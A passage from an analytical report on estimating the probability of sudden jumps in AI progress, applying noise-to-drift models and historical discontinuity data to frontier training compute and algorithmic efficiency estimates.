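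This was a sensible way to find the main cause of the excess error, but it is a weak test of whether single-year surprises have heavy tails, because the sum of many independent shocks over a long horizon looks increasingly normal. Short horizons are more relevant to sudden jumps, and the evidence there slightly favours heavy tails. Even with the autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond chose to match the errors, the model predicted smaller errors than they observed one and two years ahead. The one-year error was at the edge of the range expected by chance.

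They also compared the whole distribution of hindcast errors with a Student curve, and the fit was good. But they pooled every horizon up to 20 years, and the lengths of the series imply that only 684 of the 6,391 forecasts were for one year ahead. They also measured the gap between the two curves across their whole range, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in the tail would barely affect the result. And because each volatility was estimated from only five changes, the Student curve already had a heavy tail, which could hide a moderately heavy tail in the technologies themselves.

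An alternative is to count the years that lie far from their own series' average. This is harder with short series, because an extreme year also raises the estimated volatility. With m yearly changes, no year can lie more than (m − 1) ÷ √m estimated standard deviations from the average, which is 3.2 for 12 changes. Of the 53 series, 29 have 15 changes or fewer, and none of those can contain a year 3.75 standard deviations from the average, however large the jump. A fair count would have to exclude the year being tested from the volatility estimate.

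### What a thousand years of data can exclude

The 53 series contain 949 yearly changes, which limits what they can reveal about rare events. If an event has a yearly probability of p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent years is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So if an event has never happened in n years, 3 ÷ n is roughly the highest yearly probability still compatible with the data. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 949 changes, the limit is 0.32% a year.

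Suppose someone knew the true volatility of every series and found no upward surprise of at least 3.75 standard deviations, which is the size of a three-year jump at a ratio of 0.8. Student noise with 3 degrees of freedom would produce about 3.5 such surprises in 949 years, with a 3% chance of producing none, so finding none would be fairly good evidence against Student noise of this kind. It would be much stronger evidence against the power law with exponent 2, which would produce about 11.

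The data soon become useless for larger jumps. Student noise would produce on average only 0.8 surprises the size of a five-year jump, with a 45% chance of none. A separate jump process with λ = 0.001 would produce no jumps in 39% of such datasets. Lowering the upper limit on the probability of a ten-year jump to the Student figure of 1 in 9,300 would require about 28,000 years of data without one.

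These figures assume that the years are independent. Of the 53 series, 39 are chemicals and metals, many of them covering the same decades, and a boom or a shortage can move several at once. If the 949 changes carried only as much information as 300 independent ones, the limit would rise to 1%. A single AI series with 15 yearly changes could not exclude an event with a yearly probability of 18%. Any estimate below these limits comes from the forecaster's choice of curve. The 4 in 10^36 in the first table, for example, comes from assuming a normal distribution, and no amount of data on technology could confirm it.

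### AI Impacts' search for large jumps

AI Impacts instead searched history for the jumps themselves. Its researchers examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and found 88 discontinuities, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 exceeded a hundred years. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can break several trends at once. Only 20 of the discontinuities were clear departures from a well-formed trend, and 14 of those exceeded a hundred years. Ten events account for these 14, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each event as contributing more to some measure than another century on the old trend would have.

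The sizes of the discontinuities look nothing like a normal or even a Student tail. Discontinuities of a hundred years were only 2.3 times rarer than those of ten, whereas Student noise with 3 degrees of freedom would make them about a thousand times rarer. The rare-jump model fits this better because it treats very large jumps as a separate population. But part of the pattern comes from measuring jumps in years of past progress, since any real advance on a nearly flat trend equals a very long stretch of that progress. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure standing at the time.

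The kind of measure also made a large difference. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and accounted for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six trends tracked something closer to how well a product does its job. They had only two discontinuities, neither larger than a hundred years of progress. Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, a neural network, did not produce one in image recognition when it won the main competition in 2012. This is mildly reassuring for broad measures of AI, though the ten-year threshold leaves out smaller jumps.

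AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain large jumps, so it describes its counts as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. It may still have missed some jumps, because it studied several trends for only part of their history. It also excludes measures that start from zero, where the first success counts as infinitely many years of progress and the logarithm of the starting value is undefined.

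Turning the counts into a yearly probability requires a denominator, and AI Impacts offers several. Large, clear discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year across trends. Dividing discontinuities by all the years in all the trends gives about 0.02%, but that total includes thousands of early years with poor data. Measured per new data point, the rate was 1.4%. In a field that sets one record a year, the per-record rate implies a 13% chance of such a jump within a decade, while the 0.1% yearly rate implies 1%. Past records were often many years apart, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the risk comes with each year or with each new record.

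### The dispute over a base rate

In *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a transcript of an online discussion, Rohin Shah and Rob Bensinger disagree about whether such history should inform forecasts of AI at all. Shah starts from about 5%, supposing that one technology in 20 produced a sudden jump in something people care about. He thinks this estimate should stand unless he learns something specific about AI that warrants changing it, just as one can doubt that a stranger has a fake skeleton at home without knowing anything about her.

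Bensinger replies that once people know they are building something like a new human mind, the base rate "just goes out the window". His example is a forecaster in 1800 who learns that new physics will make it possible to destroy a city with one bomb. The history of boats and buildings would be almost no help in predicting the bomb's power. Shah agrees that entirely new physics would be a reason to abandon the 5%, but he doubts that general intelligence differs that much from a larger version of existing AI. Counting past jumps cannot settle this disagreement. In terms of the noise model, Bensinger denies that AI will remain stationary.

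A commenter objected that 5% was too low. In a sample of 50 technologies meant to be roughly random, the commenter had judged that 12, or 24%, showed a big discontinuity at some point. One reply accepted 24% for the whole history of a field but gave a much lower figure for a discontinuity at the moment AI becomes general. Another reply disputed one of the 12 cases, the transistor. The type of transistor used in modern chips appeared in 1959, and computing per dollar kept improving at practically the same rate.

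The 24% and the 5% measure different things, and neither is a yearly probability. If a field's history lasts 100 years, a 24% chance of at least one big jump corresponds to a λ of 0.27% a year. If it lasts 300 years, λ is 0.09%. The sample includes printing and the petroleum industry, whose histories go back much further than 300 years. Whether a jump counted as "big" was also a personal judgement, with no fixed threshold in years. A forecaster can take at most a rough range for λ from these sources, perhaps 0.02% to 0.3% a year, for jumps far larger than three years.

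### Reporting a range

If a forecaster averages the tails instead of choosing one, the result depends mostly on the weight given to the heavier tail. Someone who is 95% confident in normal noise and 5% confident in the Student tail would put the chance of a three-year jump at 0.027%, with about 70% of that coming from the Student tail. Raising the 5% to 10% would increase the chance to 0.045%.

Forecasters should give a range across tails rather than a single figure, and name the assumption behind each end. They should also state the ratio and the number of yearly changes. For a series with 15 changes and a ratio of 0.8, the yearly chance of a one-year jump is between 6% and 12%. For a three-year jump, it ranges from 0.14% with normal noise and uncertain volatility to 1.2% with the power law. The 0.009% from the first table doesn't belong in the range because it holds only if the forecaster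 knows the volatility exactly. For a ten-year jump, forecasters can't get a usable lower end from the series itself. They can offer an upper figure of around 0.1% if they state that it rests on an assumed power law or on the history of other technologies.

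## Applying the method to training compute

Training compute suits the method well because it is a physical quantity with no maximum score, and Epoch AI has estimates for hundreds of models. But developers rarely publish the figure, so most of the series consists of outside estimates, and errors in those estimates can look like jumps.

### How researchers estimate compute

Researchers can start from the hardware or from the model:

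- FLOP = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation
- FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are fragments of text. The factor of 6 arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when training corrects the model.

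Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can be used to check one formula against the other. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. In the public database *Compute-intensive models*, these numbers give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching Meta's published figure. Epoch AI lists 16,384 H100 chips for the run. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation the run would take 67 days. If utilisation was actually 30%, a compute estimate based on the number of chips and the training time would be a third too high if it assumed 40%.

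When a developer discloses neither the chips nor the data it used, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. At fivefold yearly growth, a factor of 2.2 equals half a year of progress and a factor of 5 equals a full year. The method also fails for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on the extra compute they use while answering. Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and labelled only nine of the estimates high-precision.

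Even high-precision estimates change. That list gives Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's table of training clusters gives it 3.5 × 10^26. For GPT-4.5, the list gives 6.4 × 10^25 and the table gives 2.1 × 10^26. The largest revision is to two Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. An earlier review by Epoch AI put both above 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times any previous model. The cluster table puts them at 3.4 × 10^20 and 6.5 × 10^20, at least 150 times lower, which is a correction as large as a three-year jump.

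### The growth rate and its breaks

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. In natural logarithms, the drift is 1.61 a year, with an interval from 1.39 to 1.79.

This rate has not held throughout the history of AI. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months once deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, took off. Measured against the old trend, each year at the new rate brought 3.3 years of progress, which is a jump of 2.3 years. In late 2015, firms also began to train large models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models,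 which put the large models 1.7 to 3.3 years ahead at the new rate.

Growth at the frontier then slowed. Using data to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year after about 2018, or 3.3-fold if the fit includes the two AlphaGo models with their old compute values. A possible reason is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly until they passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but if it is right, the years before 2018 overstate how easily compute can jump now.

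### Fitting the record

The cluster table also lists dates and compute for notable models up to September 2025, which is enough to fit the frontier series directly. The largest known model at the end of each year was:

| Year | Largest model to date | FLOP | Growth in the year | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AlphaStar | 1.1 × 10^23 | – | – |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.8-fold | 1.04 |
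| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10^24 | 6.5-fold | 1.86 |
| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.35-fold | 0.30 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 18.5-fold | 2.92 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | none | 0 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10-fold | 2.30 |

The average log change is 1.40, or growth of 4.1-fold a year, and the volatility is 1.15. The noise-to-drift ratio is therefore 0.82, close to the 0.77 that Farmer and Lafond's straight line predicts for a technology growing fivefold a year. With only six changes, the ratio's standard error is almost 0.4. Allowing for the uncertainty in drift and volatility, the chance of a one-year jump is about 15%, and the chance of a three-year jump is about 1%.

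A straight line through the seven levels explains 97% of their variation, which makes the series look smoother than it is. The levels still scatter around the line by 0.60 log units, or a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI's interval for yearly growth, fourfold to sixfold, is also narrow because it reflects how precisely many models together estimate one fixed slope. If the record instead follows a random walk, six changes give a 90% interval of 1.6-fold to 10.5-fold.

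However, the compute record looks less like a random walk than Farmer and Lafond's technologies did. Fast years tended to follow fast years in their data, but here fast and slow years alternate. Over the 15 yearly changes since 2010, the correlation between one year's change and the next is −0.52, which is about two standard errors below zero and almost exactly what noise around a fixed trend would produce. Since 2019, growth over any two consecutive years has stayed between 9-fold and 25-fold, whereas a random walk with a volatility of 1.15 would typically miss its two-year forecast by a factor of five. Surprises seem to fade within a year or two, so the one-year figures above overstate the chance of a lasting lead.

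### Other rules and starting dates

The next table repeats the calculation with other choices. The last column uses the Student distribution, as in the procedure for a single series.

| Series | Growth per year | Volatility | Ratio | Jump of 3 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record at year-end, 2019–2025 | 4.1-fold | 1.15 | 0.82 | 1.0% |
| Record at mid-year, 2019–2025 | 5.9-fold | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.5% |
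| Record at year-end, 2016–2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Record at year-end, 2010–2025 | 4.6-fold | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.4% |
| The same, counting models from before 2010 | 3.7-fold | 1.47 | 1.12 | 1.1% |
| Average of the five largest, 2019–2025 | 3.9-fold | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.03% |

The longer series have higher ratios but not always higher probabilities, because more data make the tail of the Student distribution thinner. A single model can also change the results a lot. In 2014 a Google language model called SNM-skip raised the record 115-fold over the year, a jump of 2.1 years and the largest since 2010. Without it, the ratio for 2010–2025 falls from 0.93 to 0.76. Two language models from 2007 were so large for their time that, if they are included, nobody broke the record until 2013.

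The five-model average is much smoother, partly because a very large new model is only one of five members and the older ones stay in the average. It also depends on what counts as a separate model. Google's PaLM and three models built on it fill four of the five places at the end of 2022, and counting these four as one model raises the ratio from 0.36 to 0.50. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as the ten largest at the time of release, while a later version uses the five largest. This choice of cut-off heavily affects the volatility but hardly affects the growth rate, which lay between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold from 2010 to May 2024 for every cut-off from five to 20 models.

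Using all notable models is a mistake for this purpose, because their scatter around the trend line only shows that people train small and large models in the same year. The scatter is a factor of about 64, if Epoch AI's published errors are in powers of ten, as the widths of its intervals suggest. That equals 2.9 years of progress, which the core formula would turn into a 15% yearly chance of a three-year jump. Averaging each year's models doesn't solve the problem, because with about 23 estimates a year, the luck of which models enter the database would by itself produce a ratio of almost 0.9.

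### What the scatter consists of

Release timing matters most in the recent record. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 6 December 2023. If it had announced the same model four weeks later, the 2023 record would have been GPT-4 Turbo's 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth would have been eightfold in 2023 and 2.3-fold in 2024, instead of 18.5-fold in 2023 and none in 2024. The ratio would fall from 0.82 to 0.57, and the chance of a three-year jump would fall from 1% to about 0.2%.

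If each record carries an independent estimation error of a factor of 1.5, these errors account for about a quarter of the variance in yearly changes, and removing them lowers the ratio to about 0.7. Errors also bias the record upwards, since a model whose compute is overestimated is more likely to set the record.

The rest comes from real decisions about spending and hardware. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year according to *Trends in AI*, so higher spending explains about three quarters of the growth in compute. A single firm's budget can grow faster or slower. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute rises fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Clusters grow in steps, because a new site opens all at once. Gemini 1.0 Ultra trained on 57,000 chips, while xAI used 80,000 for Grok 3 and 200,000 for Grok 4. The two Grok models account for the entire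 rise in the record in 2025.

### The largest run need not be the best model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and focused on post-training, the training that follows the initial pass through text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models.

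GPT-5 therefore does not show up in the compute record. Yet the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts it roughly a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5. Better methods can reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a smooth compute series doesn't rule out a jump in capability. A jump in compute could also produce a disappointing model.

### What a three-year jump would require

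At fivefold yearly growth, a three-year jump means 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times more compute than the trend predicts. The starting point is Grok 4, the largest known training run. The table shows what its successor one year later would need for a 100-day run at 40% utilisation. Capacity is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. The power and cost figures are scaled up from those of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, which according to Epoch AI has 700,000 H100-equivalents, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

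| Outcome | FLOP | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.7 million | 1.1 GW | $36 billion |
| Jump of 1 year | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.6 million | 5.7 GW | $180 billion |
| Jump of 2 years | 6.3 × 10^28 | 18 million | 28 GW | $900 billion |
| Jump of 3 years | 3.1 × 10^29 | 90 million | 140 GW | $4.5 trillion |

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A three-year jump would take 60 data centres of that size, or about 16 if the run lasted a full year. Epoch AI puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year, so the hardware for 60 would cost more than four years of that spending. More efficient chips would lower the cost, but starting from Grok 4 understates the hardware needed, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and the trend had risen more than eightfold by November 2026. Starting from the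 trend instead would multiply every row by about eight.

Physical capacity therefore limits how large a jump can be. The fit puts the chance of a three-year jump in compute at about 1%, and the power law from the previous section would give a similar figure, but neither accounts for whether the chips exist. With that limit included, the chance for the coming year is close to zero. A one-year jump is still possible. Colossus 2 could deliver one from Grok 4's level in about eight months, and Meta's planned Hyperion site, which is expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could do so in just under 100 days.

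Construction also gives advance notice of a jump in training compute. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI tracks the sites using satellite images and permits. If a jump needs new buildings, a list of sites under construction is better evidence of whether it is coming than the noise in the past fifteen years of the trend.

A firm can get around these limits by reallocating its existing compute. Epoch AI, drawing on media reports, found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. Managers could redirect those chips within weeks, and satellite images would not show the change. For runs of equal length, reallocation can produce a one-year jump only if the on-trend run would use less than 20% of the firm's compute. The limit is 4% for a two-year jump and 0.8% for a three-year jump. The firm would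 also have to stop its other research and link chips at several sites. Reallocation is therefore a good reason to keep one-year jumps in the forecast, and perhaps two-year jumps, but a weak reason to keep three-year jumps. Renting could add more compute, since the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute.

The same limits could slow the trend. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold if every run had lasted one year. Developers can't keep lengthening their runs indefinitely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing even more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year. If training compute slowed to that rate, a three-year jump would mean 16 times the trend instead of 125, which is far easier to reach. A forecaster should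 then report the size of a jump as a multiple of compute as well as in years, because the same number of years would represent a much smaller increase.

### The missing models of 2025 and 2026

The cluster table has no compute figure for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4, and more data is missing for 2026. More than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, so newer flagships such as Claude Mythos Preview either used less compute or have no public estimate. Public figures also appear to be missing for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI in November 2026.

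Treating the missing year as a year without growth would lower the drift from 1.40 to 1.20 and raise the ratio from 0.82 to 0.98. Assuming fivefold growth would lower the ratio to 0.74, but only because the forecaster had added an ordinary year by hand. The chance of a three-year jump is 1.4% in the first case and 0.4% in the second, before any allowance for physical limits. A better approach is to end the fit in 2025 and widen the forecast to cover the time since. If a developer later discloses a very large run, the growth belongs to the years in which it happened, because entering it all in the year of the disclosure would create a false jump.

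## Applying the method to algorithmic efficiency

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model, because its methods had improved. Algorithmic efficiency measures such improvements. If a new model matches last year's best with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled, a gain of 1.10 in natural logarithms. The measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the broader term "software progress".

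The many estimates of the average yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about twofold to 60-fold. But nobody appears to have published a series of gains for individual years, and without one a forecaster can't calculate the volatility in the usual way.

### Two ways to measure a gain

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to retrain old and new models to the same score and compare the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 image-recognition models and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

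The result depends on the chosen score. Early models can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so better methods seem to matter less. A hard score may be almost out of reach for an early model at any scale, so better methods seem to explain nearly everything.

The other way uses published models and a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from

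error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. They then added time by replacing N and D with effective values that grow at constant rates:

- effective N = N × exp(a × years elapsed)
- effective D = D × exp(b × years elapsed)

Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed error falls by a factor of exp(a + b) each year. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a halving time of 9 months (interval 4 to 25 months). Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the same result as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.24 to 0.78).

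This method can't produce a volatility because a and b are constants, so the fitted efficiency rises by the same percentage every year. The scatter around the fit shows how much models differ from one another, including models from the same year.

### Recent estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the contributions of compute and methods with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

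Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Using k from each generation separately gave factors of 5, 4 and 20, with intervals that together ran from 1 to 50. When the researchers used the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was 9.

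The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, used a simpler method. For each score on a combined benchmark index, it took each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median gain of 16-fold a year for 2023–2025 and a weighted mean of about 60-fold. Estimates for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The highest estimate is based on six models released within seven months, and excluding it lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to 25-fold.

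In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. The author reran the analysis without them and got a mean of 44-fold and the same median. The critic then withdrew the claim.

MIRI's estimate is of the catch-up rate, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone already has. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, lets them do this with little compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy, so the catch-up rate is probably too high to use as the drift when estimating the probability of a jump at the frontier.

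Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, returned to retraining. They compared old and new language-model designs at small scale, extrapolated the differences to larger scales, and estimated that efficiency grew only 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling price of running open models at a fixed score. The pooled rate is 0.92 log units a year, or 2.5-fold.

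| Source | Data and method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Vision, retraining, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Vision, published models | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language, scaling law, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, retraining and extrapolation, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 (sensitivity test) |
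| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scale, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| The same | Capability scale, best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Catch-up at fixed scores, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from a review of the literature | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

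The lower estimates mostly cover training on raw text up to 2023, while the higher ones include later models and some of the training done after the raw-text stage. Progress may also have accelerated, but the change of method makes that hard to tell. Even the older intervals may be too narrow. When Epoch AI recalculated the 2024 language estimate with updated data, the interval widened to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. In its review, Epoch AI also accepts economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that such fits can be badly biased because they assume every developer's methods are equally good at any given date.

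### An uncertain average is not a volatile year

The range of 1 to 50 describes uncertainty about the drift, not how erratic progress was. Most of its width comes from not knowing k, so the researchers would have reported a wide range even if efficiency had risen exactly sixfold every year, with no volatility. A forecaster who uses that width as the volatility, K, will get the wrong probability for a jump.

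If 1 to 50 is treated as a 95% interval, it runs from 0 to 3.9 in natural logarithms. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.0, called s here, around a drift of 1.8. Over τ years, the two kinds of uncertainty add up to a forecast variance of

K² × τ + s² × τ²

This is the earlier forecast formula with s² in place of K²/m, because the uncertainty about the drift now comes from the measurement method as well as the short record. The next table shows the typical forecast error in log units, assuming for illustration a true volatility of 0.5.

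| Years ahead | From a volatility of 0.5 | From a drift uncertainty of 1.0 | If the 1.0 is entered as volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

The last two columns agree one year ahead, so the mistake is easy to miss. At five years, the correct treatment gives an error factor of about 150, while the mistaken one gives a factor of 9.

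The mistake has the opposite effect on jumps, making them look too likely. Entering 1.0 as the volatility gives a noise-to-drift ratio of 0.56 and, with normal noise, a 3.7% yearly chance of a one-year jump. A volatility of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.28 and a chance of about 1 in 5,800, which is roughly 200 times lower. The mistaken ratio doesn't look odd because hard disks have almost the same one.

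A forecaster who expects a sixfold gain in a year and sees a 36-fold gain would record a jump of one year. But if the true rate is 36-fold a year, the forecaster had the wrong trend, and the same "jump" happened in past years and will happen again next year. With a volatility of 1.0, each year would instead be a separate draw, and the chance of at least one such jump in a decade would be 31%.

An error in k also inflates both the drift and the volatility, so much of it cancels out of the noise-to-drift ratio. The yearly capability gain from better methods ranges only from 0.26 to 0.40 units across the three LLaMA generations, although the efficiency rate ranges from 4-fold to 20-fold.

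A simulation can separate uncertainty about the drift from yearly surprises by drawing one drift for each simulated future and a new surprise for each year within it. A jump is then a year whose progress exceeds the drift drawn for that future. The simulation has to exclude draws with a drift near zero, because a year of progress has no meaningful size in those futures. Tadepalli takes the first of these steps, drawing one constant rate per simulation to test whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

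### What a tenfold gain is worth

The drift still matters a great deal because it determines how many years of progress a given gain represents:

years of progress = ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly rate)

A tenfold gain is a realistic example. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run.

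| Yearly rate | Tenfold gain in years of progress | Jump if the tenfold gain is the whole year's progress | Gain beyond trend needed for a three-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.1 years | 27-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 0.3 years | 216-fold |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | none | 4,096-fold |
| 60-fold | 0.56 | none | 216,000-fold |

The second column gives the size of the jump if the tenfold gain comes on top of an ordinary year's progress. If the tenfold gain is the year's only progress, the jump is smaller by an ordinary year's progress. With a trend of 16-fold a year, a year whose only advance was a tenfold breakthrough would be below trend.

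The same discovery can therefore count as a two-year jump or no jump, depending on a rate that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. As with training compute, forecasters should give the multiple as well as the years. They should also check whether the trend already includes the breakthrough they are measuring. MIRI's rates cover the period when reasoning models appeared, so a comparison of reasoning models with those rates uses a baseline that already includes part of the breakthrough.

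### The transformer and other outliers

The best evidence on how unevenly efficiency has grown comes from retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. They compared transformers, the design introduced in 2017 that underlies today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They also tested smaller changes, such as different ways of normalising signals inside the network, by removing them individually and in combination.

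Most of the smaller changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Their gains also overlapped. The separate gains, including the transformer's, multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. A yearly series built by multiplying published gains would therefore overstate progress.

Most of the total gain came from two changes, the transformer and better-balanced training. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the gain in efficiency since 2012 was 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and better-balanced training contributed a factor of 3.7. The change in training followed a 2022 finding, known as Chinchilla, that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. On a log scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress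 has been more punctuated than smooth trends suggest.

The transformer's advantage depends on the scale at which it is measured. It was 7.9-fold at an easy score and 29-fold at a harder one. The researchers put it at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. At their average rate of progress, 2.1-fold a year, these gains equal 2.8, 4.5, 5.9 and 7.9 years. According to the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the advantage.

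The efficiency gain from the transformer was therefore partly a jump and partly a trend. Developers could get a gain of up to about 77-fold from it in 2017, and the rest came gradually as they trained larger models. A jump in compute could also produce a jump in measured efficiency without any new idea. Useful methods can go unnoticed for years because they look unimpressive in small tests. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2.

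In a rough yearly series, the volatility depends heavily on how quickly the transformer's gain arrived. Suppose the transformer's 77-fold gain all arrived in 2017, the 3.7-fold gain from balanced training all arrived in 2022, and the remaining 12-fold gain was spread evenly over the 11 years. The drift is then 0.74, the volatility is 1.33, and the ratio of volatility to drift is 1.8, with a jump of 5.2 years in 2017. If developers instead took three years to adopt the transformer, the volatility falls to 0.71, the ratio falls to about 1, and the series has three successive jumps of 1.3 years.

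The result also depends on the choice of trend. Excluding the transformer's 77-fold gain from the average lowers the trend to 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the gain equals almost 13 years of progress, which exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Normal noise fits a series with one large jump badly, since a standard deviation 1.8 times the mean yearly gain implies that efficiency falls in 29% of years. A separate process for rare jumps fits better, but its rate is hard to estimate, because one event in 11 years is compatible with any yearly probability from about 0.2% to 50%. The period is also not a random sample, since researchers chose to study it partly because it included the transformer.

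The sizes of the two large gains are also uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the extrapolation extends to about 10^22. Changing the gap between the two scaling curves by 25% moves the total from 3,360-fold to anywhere between 485- and 35,860-fold. Some of the gain from balanced training also came from correcting an earlier mistake, since a 2020 scaling rule had led developers to favour model size over data. It isn't known how many developers followed that rule.

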